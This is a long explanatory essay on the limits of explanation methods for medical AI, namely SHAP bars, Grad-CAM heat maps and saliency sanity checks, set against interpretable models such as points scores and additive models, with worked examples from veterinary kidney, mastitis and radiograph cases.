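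Breaking the correlations ensures that an unused input gets no credit, but a vet can still misread the result. Creatinine depends on muscle as well as kidneys, so a model could use a measure of muscle to correct the creatinine reading. Muscle would then get a bar even if it had no link to kidney disease across all the cats. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give credit to suppressors, including LIME, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP. The bar is faithful because the model does use muscle, but it is not evidence that muscle has anything to do with the disease.

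When many inputs are related, models that perform equally well may also rely on different ones. *Signal or noise?* tested this on electrocardiograms, which are long series of closely related voltage readings. Networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training all performed well, but their attributions correlated at only 0.52 on average. If the maker of the kidney software retrains its model, the vet may see quite different reasons for nearly the same predictions.

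### Inputs that act together

A list that gives each input its own share of a prediction can't show what the inputs do in combination, and this matters more as the combinations get larger. Suppose a model raises a patient's risk from 10% to 70% only if twenty conditions are all present. Each condition has a Shapley value of 3 points, so someone reading the chart would expect the risk to fall to 67% without one of them, when it would actually fall to 10%. No other list would solve this, because it would have to give every condition 60 points to be right about the removal of any one, and the total would be 1,200 points instead of 60.

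*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for networks that make predictions by adding up separate contributions. It proves that when inputs are multiplied together in certain ways, even the best possible set of single-input contributions must contain errors, and it calculates that the total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But that total covers every possible group of inputs, and the number of groups also grows exponentially, so part of the increase comes from counting more groups.

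The software could list the joint effects separately. Three inputs have three pairs, which would fit on a screen, but 2,000 inputs have 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the vet sees a bar of 32.5 for creatinine on a SHAP chart and wonders whether a slightly higher reading would have raised the cat's risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, no rule for answering this from the chart alone is reliably better than guessing.

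The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the effects of many tiny changes on the way from the baseline to the patient.

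There are also two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and some reference patients lie outside the small range that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and in a different way, made up of straight-line pieces, further off. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

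Two small models show why the bar isn't enough. Both use only creatinine, and the reference group is two cats with readings of 100 and 140 micromoles per litre.

| Creatinine | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (reference cat) | 30% | 30% |
| 140 (reference cat) | 45% | 45% |
| 220 | 60% | 80% |
| 230 (our cat) | 70% | 70% |
| 240 | 80% | 60% |

The reference cats average 37.5% in both models, so creatinine gets 70 − 37.5 = 32.5 points in both. But a slightly higher reading raises the risk in model A and lowers it in model B. The proof generalises this example. Given any behaviour near the patient and any chosen attribution, someone can adjust the model far from the patient to produce that attribution. An input with a bar of zero can therefore have a strong effect close to the patient's value.

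Now take any rule for reading the direction off the bar. Call its worst-case chance of being right about a model with rising risk its specificity, and its worst-case chance of being right about a model with falling risk its sensitivity. By the theorem,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit.

This is a worst-case result. No sensible developer would expect risk to fall as creatinine rises past 230, and training on real cats may seldom produce model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how often the problem arises in less contrived conditions. For one very simple family of formulas, they proved that the sign of the attribution would be wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five data tables (wine, credit, chess, bacteria and shellfish) and three sets of images, then compared the attributions with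 what happened when they moved one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

None of this was clinical data, so the exact results may not carry over to a kidney model. But most of the tables had only about ten inputs. The theorem depends on how flexible the model is, and a model can be too flexible even with that few. Thousands of inputs make the problem worse mainly because developers tend to use very flexible networks to handle them.

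The theorem leaves open several ways to learn how a model behaves. If the model is a weighted sum, most attribution methods describe its behaviour correctly. For a very small change in a single input, the plain gradient gives the effect. A person with access to the model can also change the input, run the model again and look at the new output.

Günther and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a broader question. They imagine someone who knows the type of model but not which model of that type made the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate models, measured by how well the candidates could fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees with few levels. The researchers assume that the software calculates every value exactly, so more computing power wouldn't change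 their results.

This standard is strict, because an explanation can rule out some models and be true of this cat without counting as informative. Still, the vet usually wants to know whether the model would treat the next cat the same way. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could help by disclosing how simple or stable the model is, or by giving an explanation that holds for all inputs close to this patient's.

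### Why 62 mastitis alerts were wrong

The company smaXtec sells a sensor that sits in the reticulum, a chamber of the cow's stomach. It measures temperature, movement and rumination, and estimates how much the cow drinks. The company's software detects departures from the cow's normal temperature and raises an alert for suspected mastitis. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 alerts on nine German dairy farms in 2025. Farm staff examined the cow and took milk samples after each alert, and the researchers contacted the farm again four days later.

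Staff found clinical mastitis, with visible changes in the milk or udder, after 40 of the 102 alerts (39.2%). They found 21 of these cases on the day they took the samples and 19 in the following four days. The researchers had expected 80% when they planned the study. On one farm all nine alerts were right, while on another only one of 17 was. The study didn't follow cows without alerts, so the number of cases the system missed is unknown.

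The company keeps the algorithm secret, along with its thresholds, its training data and the weight it gives to each measurement. Pries and colleagues therefore couldn't say what had set off the 62 alerts that weren't followed by clinical mastitis. Hot weather, estrus (the fertile period), feeding and drinking all affect a cow's temperature and may have caused some of them. The software may also have detected subclinical mastitis, which causes no visible changes. Treatment may have stopped other cases from developing, since 39 of the 62 cows received an anti-inflammatory drug, an antibiotic or both.

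Disclosing the thresholds and weights would have let the researchers sort the 62 alerts by what triggered them and check whether the ones caused by temperature alone fell on hot days. If the rule had been simple, a vet could have applied it by hand. A Colorado study they cite worked out a clear temperature cut-off for alerts, which makes this kind of check possible. If the algorithm had been a large network, publishing it would not have made it readable, and a bar chart of the cow's 1,008 weekly temperature readings would have had the same problems as the cat's 2,000 inputs.

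Even a simple algorithm would have left other questions open. Knowing that a temperature rise triggered an alert doesn't show whether the cow had a hidden infection or whether a drug prevented the disease. The laboratory found bacteria in 175 of the 355 udder quarters without clinical mastitis. This is consistent with hidden infections, but the researchers had no samples from cows without alerts for comparison. Only a study with such a comparison group could settle the matter, even if the company published all its code.

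### Do models need so many inputs?

One reply to these difficulties is that most clinical models use far fewer inputs. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a review in which models built on electronic health records used a median of only 27 variables. In veterinary medicine, Kokkinos, Morrison and colleagues (2022), in *An early prediction model for canine chronic kidney disease*, started with 35 kinds of data from the records of 57,402 dogs. They report that performance stopped improving after six, though they don't show the results for other numbers of inputs. The six were creatinine, urea, urine specific gravity, urine protein, weight and age. An earlier model for cats needed four. *Research Communications of the 32nd ECVIM‐CA Online Congress* includes a model for older cats that uses three blood and urine values from a single visit.

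This reply is strong for a chart of three values from one visit, which has no dilution problem and whose Shapley values a program can calculate exactly in an instant. The dog model is somewhat larger than it sounds, because it reads six kinds of data at each of many visits. Dogs with kidney disease had about 15 visits on average, which makes roughly 90 values, many of them repeats of the same test. The model also detected more cases when it had more visits before diagnosis, from 78.6% with two visits to 86.4% with four and over 92% with more. Kokkinos and colleagues suggest that some of this increase may arise because vets test an animal more often when they already suspect a problem, which would make the number of tests a shortcut.

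Urine specific gravity was missing for nearly 60% of the dogs at the time of evaluation, and the researchers used a statistical program to fill in missing test results before training. A bar for urine specific gravity could therefore reflect a filled-in value for a dog that never had the test.

A short list of inputs doesn't make the output right, either. Kokkinos and colleagues estimate that, depending on age, only 15% to 23% of the dogs their model flags at the time of diagnosis would have the disease. That is lower than the 39.2% for the secret mastitis algorithm, although the diseases and populations are very different. Shortening the list also doesn't help with models whose advantage comes from using notes or sensor streams, because removing most of the inputs may remove that advantage.

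### Grouping the inputs

If there are too many inputs to read one by one, the software can group them into things a vet recognises, such as "creatinine over the past year", "urine" and "appetite". *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* does this for signals that monitors record during surgery. It adds up the attributions within each signal instead of averaging them, so the totals still account for the whole prediction. The cat's twelve creatinine bars of about 2.7 points each would become one bar of 32.5 and return to the top of the chart.

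Adding up the bars after they have been calculated is easy, but it has two defects. Opposite effects cancel, so a group containing +20 and −18 gets a bar of 2, as if it had barely mattered. The total can also depend on how many inputs the data is divided into. If a model adds 60 points only when eleven sensor readings and one blood result are all abnormal, each of the twelve gets 5 points, so the sensor gets 55 in total and the blood result gets 5. If the software instead treats the eleven readings as a single input, the sensor and the blood result get 30 each. The model is the same in both cases, and any increase requires both the sensor and the blood result, but dividing the sensor data into eleven inputs nearly doubles the sensor's credit.

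Treating each group as one input from the start is therefore better. It also makes the calculation manageable, since 20 groups have only about a million combinations, and it stops the software from mixing one cat's creatinine history with another's. Correlations and joint effects between groups remain, and the bars still can't show the joint effects.

The hard part is choosing the groups. Weiqiu You and colleagues proved that the right groups can represent any sum of products with no error. Groups that don't match how the inputs combine leave some error. A vet would naturally group inputs by organ or by test, while the model may have learned to combine creatinine with a change in weight and a phrase in the notes. You's team also built a system that learns its own groups during training and uses at most 20 per prediction. In tests on photographs, maps of the universe and passages of text,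 it outperformed other models that build their predictions from parts. Learned groups may fit the model better, but they may not correspond to anything a vet has a name for.

### Asking the model directly

The last reply is that the vet can ask a narrower question, which is how the model's advice would change if its inputs changed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it only approximates what the model did. It cites a study in which explanations helped people predict such changes, and argues that a doctor who can make these predictions has some causal understanding of the model and can judge better how much weight to give it.

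That result is compatible with the impossibility theorem. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model in a flexible class, but a study of particular models can still find a benefit. However, a vet looking at a new model can't tell from the chart whether the method works for that model.

A veterinarian with access to the model can enter a creatinine of 180 instead of 230 and see how the risk changes, rather than inferring the effect from the chart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can work well when the question is precise. They consider models whose output can't change faster than a known rate, and ask whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. For a single input, by their formula, five runs at randomly chosen values are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may change together, it takes roughly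 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so twenty inputs would take about 200 million.

What-if questions are therefore much more useful to a vet with a specific doubt than to one who doesn't know where to look among 2,000 inputs. The vet also has to choose the change carefully. If she lowers only the latest of twelve creatinine readings, she describes a cat whose kidneys suddenly seemed to improve, which the model might treat as a laboratory error or as recovery from a short illness. To ask about a cat that never had high creatinine, she has to change all twelve readings, and perhaps the cat's urea and weight as well.

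A search for counterfactuals can find the vet some changes that would reverse the model's decision, but they may not be the nearest ones. Günther and colleagues distinguish the nearest possible change that reverses a decision from any nearby change that does so. If 180 is truly the nearest creatinine value with no alert, then every value between 180 and 230 would produce one. Practical programs usually return the first reversal that a local search finds, so the alert might also have disappeared at 215. The vet could check the values in between if there were only one input, but with 2,000 she would be relying on the search.

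All of this requires a working copy of the model that accepts altered records. Pries and colleagues didn't have one, and for some of the farms they couldn't even log in to see the alerts.

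## Heat maps on radiographs

A radiograph shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has 50,176 inputs. Nobody could read a bar chart with one bar per pixel, so the software lays colours over the image. In this heat map, also called a saliency map, red usually marks the areas that most affected the output.

Suppose the vet's next patient is a nine-year-old dog with a cough. She takes a radiograph of his chest from the side, and the software gives an 85% probability of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heat map shows a red patch over the heart.

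### How Grad-CAM makes the map

The models that read radiographs are often convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and its responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high numbers where the pattern is present. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and their feature maps have fewer cells.

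Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what is now one of the most common ways to turn feature maps into a heat map. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. They used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between recognising whole structures and keeping track of where they are. The method works like this:

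1. Run the film through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. For each feature map, calculate how much a tiny increase in each cell would raise the score for cardiomegaly. Average this over all the cells to get the feature map's weight.
3. Multiply every feature map by its weight and add them together, cell by cell.
4. Replace any negative total with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the film, blending neighbouring cells, and colour it.

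In symbols, the weight of feature map k is

α(k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

and the heat map's value in row i and column j is

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k, i, j))

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, A(k, i, j) is the value in cell (i, j) of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. The first sum runs over the cells and the second over the feature maps.

A network with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to show what gets lost. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.2.

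| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map colours only the upper left cell, so the other three look the same to the vet. But the upper right cell counted against cardiomegaly, the lower left held evidence for and against it that cancelled out, and the lower right held no evidence. A SHAP chart would at least have shown her that something counted against the diagnosis.

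The map is coarse because the last grid has few cells. It has 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe and 7 by 7 in ResNet-18, a smaller network that veterinary researchers have used. If the film shows 35 cm of the dog's body, each ResNet-18 cell is 5 cm wide, and a nodule 1 cm across takes up less than a twentieth of one. Enlarging the grid produces smooth contours that look precise but adds no information. Each cell's number also depends on an area of film much larger than the cell.

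The averaging in step 2 also discards information about position. A cell can turn red because its feature is strong there, even if changing that cell would not affect the score. One variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

Other methods, such as guided backpropagation, work back to individual pixels and give much sharper pictures. Guided backpropagation follows the gradients back through the network and drops the negative ones at each step. But when Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal each time. They multiplied the two kinds of map together to get a sharp map that still picked out the right animal, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

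### Eleven maps of the same dog

Grad-CAM now has many variants. Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025) compared eleven methods from this family in *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*. They had 7,362 usable radiographs of dogs and cats but used only the 3,471 side views of dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise nine findings, including cardiomegaly, masses and fluid around the lungs, as well as healthy chests.

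Three vets, none of them a board-certified radiologist, judged the maps. Their experience ranged from two to more than 15 years. They reviewed 54 sets of images, each with the name of the finding above eleven overlays. For each set, a vet picked the overlay with the best colours and the one with the best location, rated those picks from 1 to 5, and then rated the other ten by how closely they resembled the picks.

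EigenGradCAM had the highest average score, at 2.57, followed by EigenCAM (2.52) and GradCAM++ (2.51). Plain Grad-CAM got 2.07, and XGradCAM had the lowest score, 1.86. The methods differed significantly for only three of the nine findings, including cardiomegaly, where the averages ranged from 1.61 to 3.31. The vets also disagreed a lot with one another. The correlations between their rankings were 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the method, where 1 would be full agreement. Across 54 sets, the three vets picked ScoreCAM's overlay as the best most often, but it still got only 31 of the 162 picks (19%) for location and the same number for colour.

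Dusza and colleagues conclude that the maps offered limited explainability and didn't substantially improve vets' diagnostic confidence. The survey gives some support to the first claim but hardly any to the second, because the vets already knew the finding and, as the survey is described, never diagnosed a dog both with and without a map. The averages are also hard to interpret. Most of the ratings measure how closely a map resembled the vet's favourite, so a score of 2 could mean that the map was poor or only that it looked different.

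EigenCAM scored highly, and the vets tended to rate it above Grad-CAM, even though only Grad-CAM's map depends on the diagnosis. EigenCAM extracts the strongest pattern in the feature maps, so if a dog had both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, it would draw the same map for each. The vets were judging plausibility, which is whether the colours fell where a vet would look, and had no way of judging whether the maps were faithful.

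### Scrambling the network

One way to test faithfulness is to damage the network on purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, until nothing the networks had learned remained. A map that reflects what the network learned should become unrecognizable.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. The maps from plain gradients and plain Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was no longer related to the original.

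In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. Someone comparing the maps by eye could still have mistaken some of them for sensible explanations. The researchers point out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a model, produces strikingly similar images. On a chest film, the edges are the ribs, the diaphragm and the border of the heart, so a map that only traced them would appear to reflect knowledge of anatomy.

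Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test in later work. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the task. It used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained network and produced a different map for a random network. A photograph with one prominent object may be a poor test, because nearly any method will outline that object. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, and the map could still misrepresent it.

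### Does the colour fall on the disease?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran similar tests on human chest radiographs. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lungs) in one set of 10,675 images and pneumonia in another of 14,863. They then scored eight kinds of map from 0 to 1 against outlines or boxes that marked the disease. A high score means that a map covers all of the diseased area and little else.

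| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best of the eight map methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline or box from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the most damaging. To get it, the researchers averaged the areas marked on earlier patients' films into one blurred shape, which they used for every new patient without looking at the film. Grad-CAM did no better than this shape for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the shape on both. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both sets of images, while Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, with a different pass mark from the one Adebayo and colleagues used.

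Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for pneumothorax ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. So the red patch, like the bars, may move when the maker retrains the model.

A map can be faithful and still score poorly for location. Doctors treat pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to recognise the tube. A faithful map would then colour the tube and score poorly, because much of the tube lies outside the outline of the disease. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their practical advice is still sound. If a clinician wants to know where the disease is, the developer should train a network to locate it instead of reading the location off a heat map.

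In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods on human chest radiographs. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best, but that all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. According to Dusza and colleagues, Grad-CAM had particular trouble with small or irregularly shaped disease, as expected from its coarse grid.

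This evidence is several years old, but newer results for Grad-CAM are no more encouraging. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist checked 150 maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper reports better maps from its own newer type of network, based on that network's attention weights. Like the 2025 veterinary comparison, this study measured whether the colours were in the right place, so it doesn't show whether either kind of map is faithful.

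### The map covers the heart

Suppose the dog's map is faithful, so the area over his heart did drive the 85%. The vet still doesn't know what about that area mattered. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not how the model used them. The reader has to guess, and clinicians tend to guess that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.

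For the dog, that guess would be that the model responded to an enlarged heart. Vets usually judge heart size by comparing the heart with the bones of the spine. But the same red patch could appear if the model had responded to a bulge at the back of the heart, where the left atrium sits, to cloudy lung lying over the heart, or to the rounder outline that hearts tend to have in barrel-chested breeds. Dusza and colleagues mention that chest shape varies widely between breeds and changes the heart's silhouette. If most of the enlarged hearts in the training films belonged to barrel-chested dogs, the model might classify a healthy bulldog's heart as enlarged, and the map would still cover the heart.

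The red patch over the heart gives the vet almost no information, though she could easily take it as confirmation. A cardiomegaly map that highlighted anything else would look absurd, and the heart is in roughly the same place on every side view. So a fixed red blob in the middle of the film would look right for nearly every dog, including those with normal hearts.

Researchers can also mistake a heat map's colours for a measure of severity. *Deep learning in veterinary medicine, an approach based on CNN* describes a model that detects lung abnormalities in radiographs of cats, with averaged Grad-CAM maps so that the vet can double-check its predictions. The paper treats areas in warm colours as strongly abnormal and those in cool colours as slightly abnormal, but Grad-CAM's colours measure how much an area contributed to the model's score. A mild change could therefore be red if the network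 detects it easily, and severe disease could have no colour if that kind of disease was rare in the training data.

A map can still be useful as a pointer. If the red patch covers a part of the lung that the vet had skimmed over, she can look again and may find something. What she finds is then evidence about the dog, and it would be equally good evidence if the map had sent her there by chance. (Whether clinicians diagnose better with heat maps is a separate question, which only trials can answer.)

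### A letter in the corner

Heat maps are most informative when they highlight an area that should have no bearing on the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of network that many groups had published early in the pandemic. Like those groups, they took radiographs of infected and uninfected people from different sources. The 408 images of COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 images without it all came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, would therefore predict the diagnosis.

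The networks did very well on new films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals. Heat maps helped explain the drop. Besides the lungs, they often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right, whose style differed between the two sources. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers used a method related to integrated gradients that scores individual pixels, so small letters showed up more clearly than they would have on a grid of 49 cells.

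DeGrave and colleagues edited films to confirm what the model used, which the heat maps could only suggest. They swapped the markers between one film with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into an even chance, and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another film, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the COVID-19 images, and the predicted odds also rose.

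They also trained a second kind of network to make uninfected films look like COVID-19 films, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The redrawn films reliably changed the COVID-19 networks' predictions. A before-and-after pair comes closer than a heat map to showing what the network responded to, because a clinician can see that the lungs became cloudier instead of just seeing red over them.

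*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts also affect diseases other than COVID-19 and other types of model, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. Veterinary films have side markers too. If a developer got most of its films of enlarged hearts from a referral hospital and its normal ones from general practices, the hospital's style of marker would predict cardiomegaly. A vet who saw a red patch on the letter "R" would immediately recognize the problem. Developers can also remove the markers. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes blanking out a 48-pixel border on every side of its external test films for this reason.

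### Shortcuts that have no location

A marker is easy to catch because it is small, sits away from the patient and obviously has nothing to do with disease. Other shortcuts overlap the anatomy. The COVID-19 maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the networks were using differences in how patients had stood for their films. They had good reasons for this interpretation, but a highlighted diaphragm doesn't show that posture is the reason, and a less suspicious reader might have taken it for a new sign of the disease.

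Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for them with networks that respond only to a particular property of the radiograph. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate infected from uninfected patients. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts.

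Grad-CAM can hide a shortcut of this kind completely. Suppose the referral hospital's X-ray machine produces films with higher contrast, and the network has learned to associate high contrast with cardiomegaly. For our dog, the contrast adds 3 points to each of the 49 cells, and the heart adds 1 point to each of four cells. In a network such as ResNet-18, the score depends on the average over all the cells, so contrast accounts for 147 of the 151 points. Software commonly stretches the colours so that the lowest cell, here 3, is clear and the highest, here 4, is red. The vet therefore sees a red heart on a clear film, although the heart contributed less than 3% of the total.

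If the colour scale started at zero, the whole radiograph would be coloured, with the heart a little redder. That would be more accurate, but the veterinarian would probably take it for a display fault. Blanking out the borders wouldn't help either, since the contrast is the same in the middle.

Someone with access to the model could find this shortcut by lowering the contrast of the whole film and checking whether the 85% falls. Testing on dogs from other clinics might also expose it, if their machines differ. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals outside the training data. If either is linked to the disease at both the original and the new hospitals, a network can use it and still do well on the external test, and the heat map may show a clinician only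 colour over the chest.

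## Models simple enough to read

Bars and heat maps describe a model after it has been trained. A developer can make them unnecessary by restricting the model's form before training, so that a person can follow how the trained model works. The three forms below are common in medicine, and the examples use invented numbers for the cat with suspected kidney disease.

### Three kidney models

A points score is the simplest.

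| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Creatinine above 140 micromoles per litre | 2 |
| Urine specific gravity below 1.035 | 1 |
| Age 10 or over | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of kidney disease | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Both laboratory cut-offs are close to the ones that *Complex Feline Disease Mapping Using a Dense Genotyping Array* used to class cats as healthy. Our cat is twelve, with a creatinine of 230 and dilute urine, so the vet can work out on paper that she scores 4 points and her risk is 73%.

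Doctors have written hundreds of such scores by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes programs that choose the findings and points from data instead. They look for the model with the smallest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of conditions)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a condition only when it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Programs that produce points scores use a smoother measure of error, but the penalty works the same way. The search is hard because points must be whole numbers. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to do this search by hand.

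A decision tree asks one question at a time:

- Creatinine 140 or below: 4% risk
- Creatinine above 140:
  - Specific gravity 1.035 or above: 15%
  - Specific gravity below 1.035:
    - Under 10 years old: 45%
    - 10 or over: 70%

The points score always adds one point for dilute urine, but in the tree dilute urine matters only when creatinine is high. The tree can therefore represent two inputs acting together.

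A generalised additive model gives each input a curve and adds up the heights:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β + f₁(creatinine) + f₂(urine) + f₃(age)

Here p is the risk, and the left side is its log-odds. The constant β is −2.2, which corresponds to the average cat's 10% risk. If the vet reads 1.8 off the creatinine curve, 0.8 off the urine curve and 0.45 off the age curve, adding them to β gives 0.85, or a risk of 70%. These numbers are steps in the model's calculation, unlike Shapley values. The vet can also follow the creatinine curve to see what a reading of 240 would do, which she can't read off a bar.

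Developers can add terms to an additive model for pairs of inputs that act together, such as f₁₂(creatinine, urine), and show each term as a coloured grid. The explainable boosting machine is a modern version of the additive model, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces it to Microsoft Research.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from human medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the rest treated as outpatients.

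Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC (the ranking measure Rajkomar and colleagues used for hospital deaths) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines.

The team was also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real, although they considered asthma a serious risk factor.

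Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data recorded who died after treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without it. A model that followed the data could have led the hospital to send patients with asthma home.

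The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns needed removing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and looked safe as a result. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

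Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original team hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these two effects have the same cause as the asthma effect, and recommend investigating before editing those terms in the model.

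A doctor can easily edit such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. But deleting the asthma term only makes the model treat asthma as harmless. Someone has to choose how much asthma should raise the risk, because the data can't show it and nobody can ethically withhold care to measure it.

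Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The same problem could arise in animals. If clinics put flat-faced dogs with pneumonia straight into intensive care, a model trained on their records could learn that a flat face lowers the risk of death.

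### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes that need explaining. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A vet given an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time doesn't know in which cases it is wrong.

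This argument is convincing when an explanation is supposed to stand in for the whole model, but it's weaker against narrower claims. For example, "At a creatinine of 180 there would have been no alert" can be exactly true of a network that nobody can read. Rudin answers that such statements leave out too much, and that many so-called explanations should be called summaries of predictions, a name that would suit most SHAP charts.

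Her main example is COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin believes that COMPAS itself would be readable if its owner published it.

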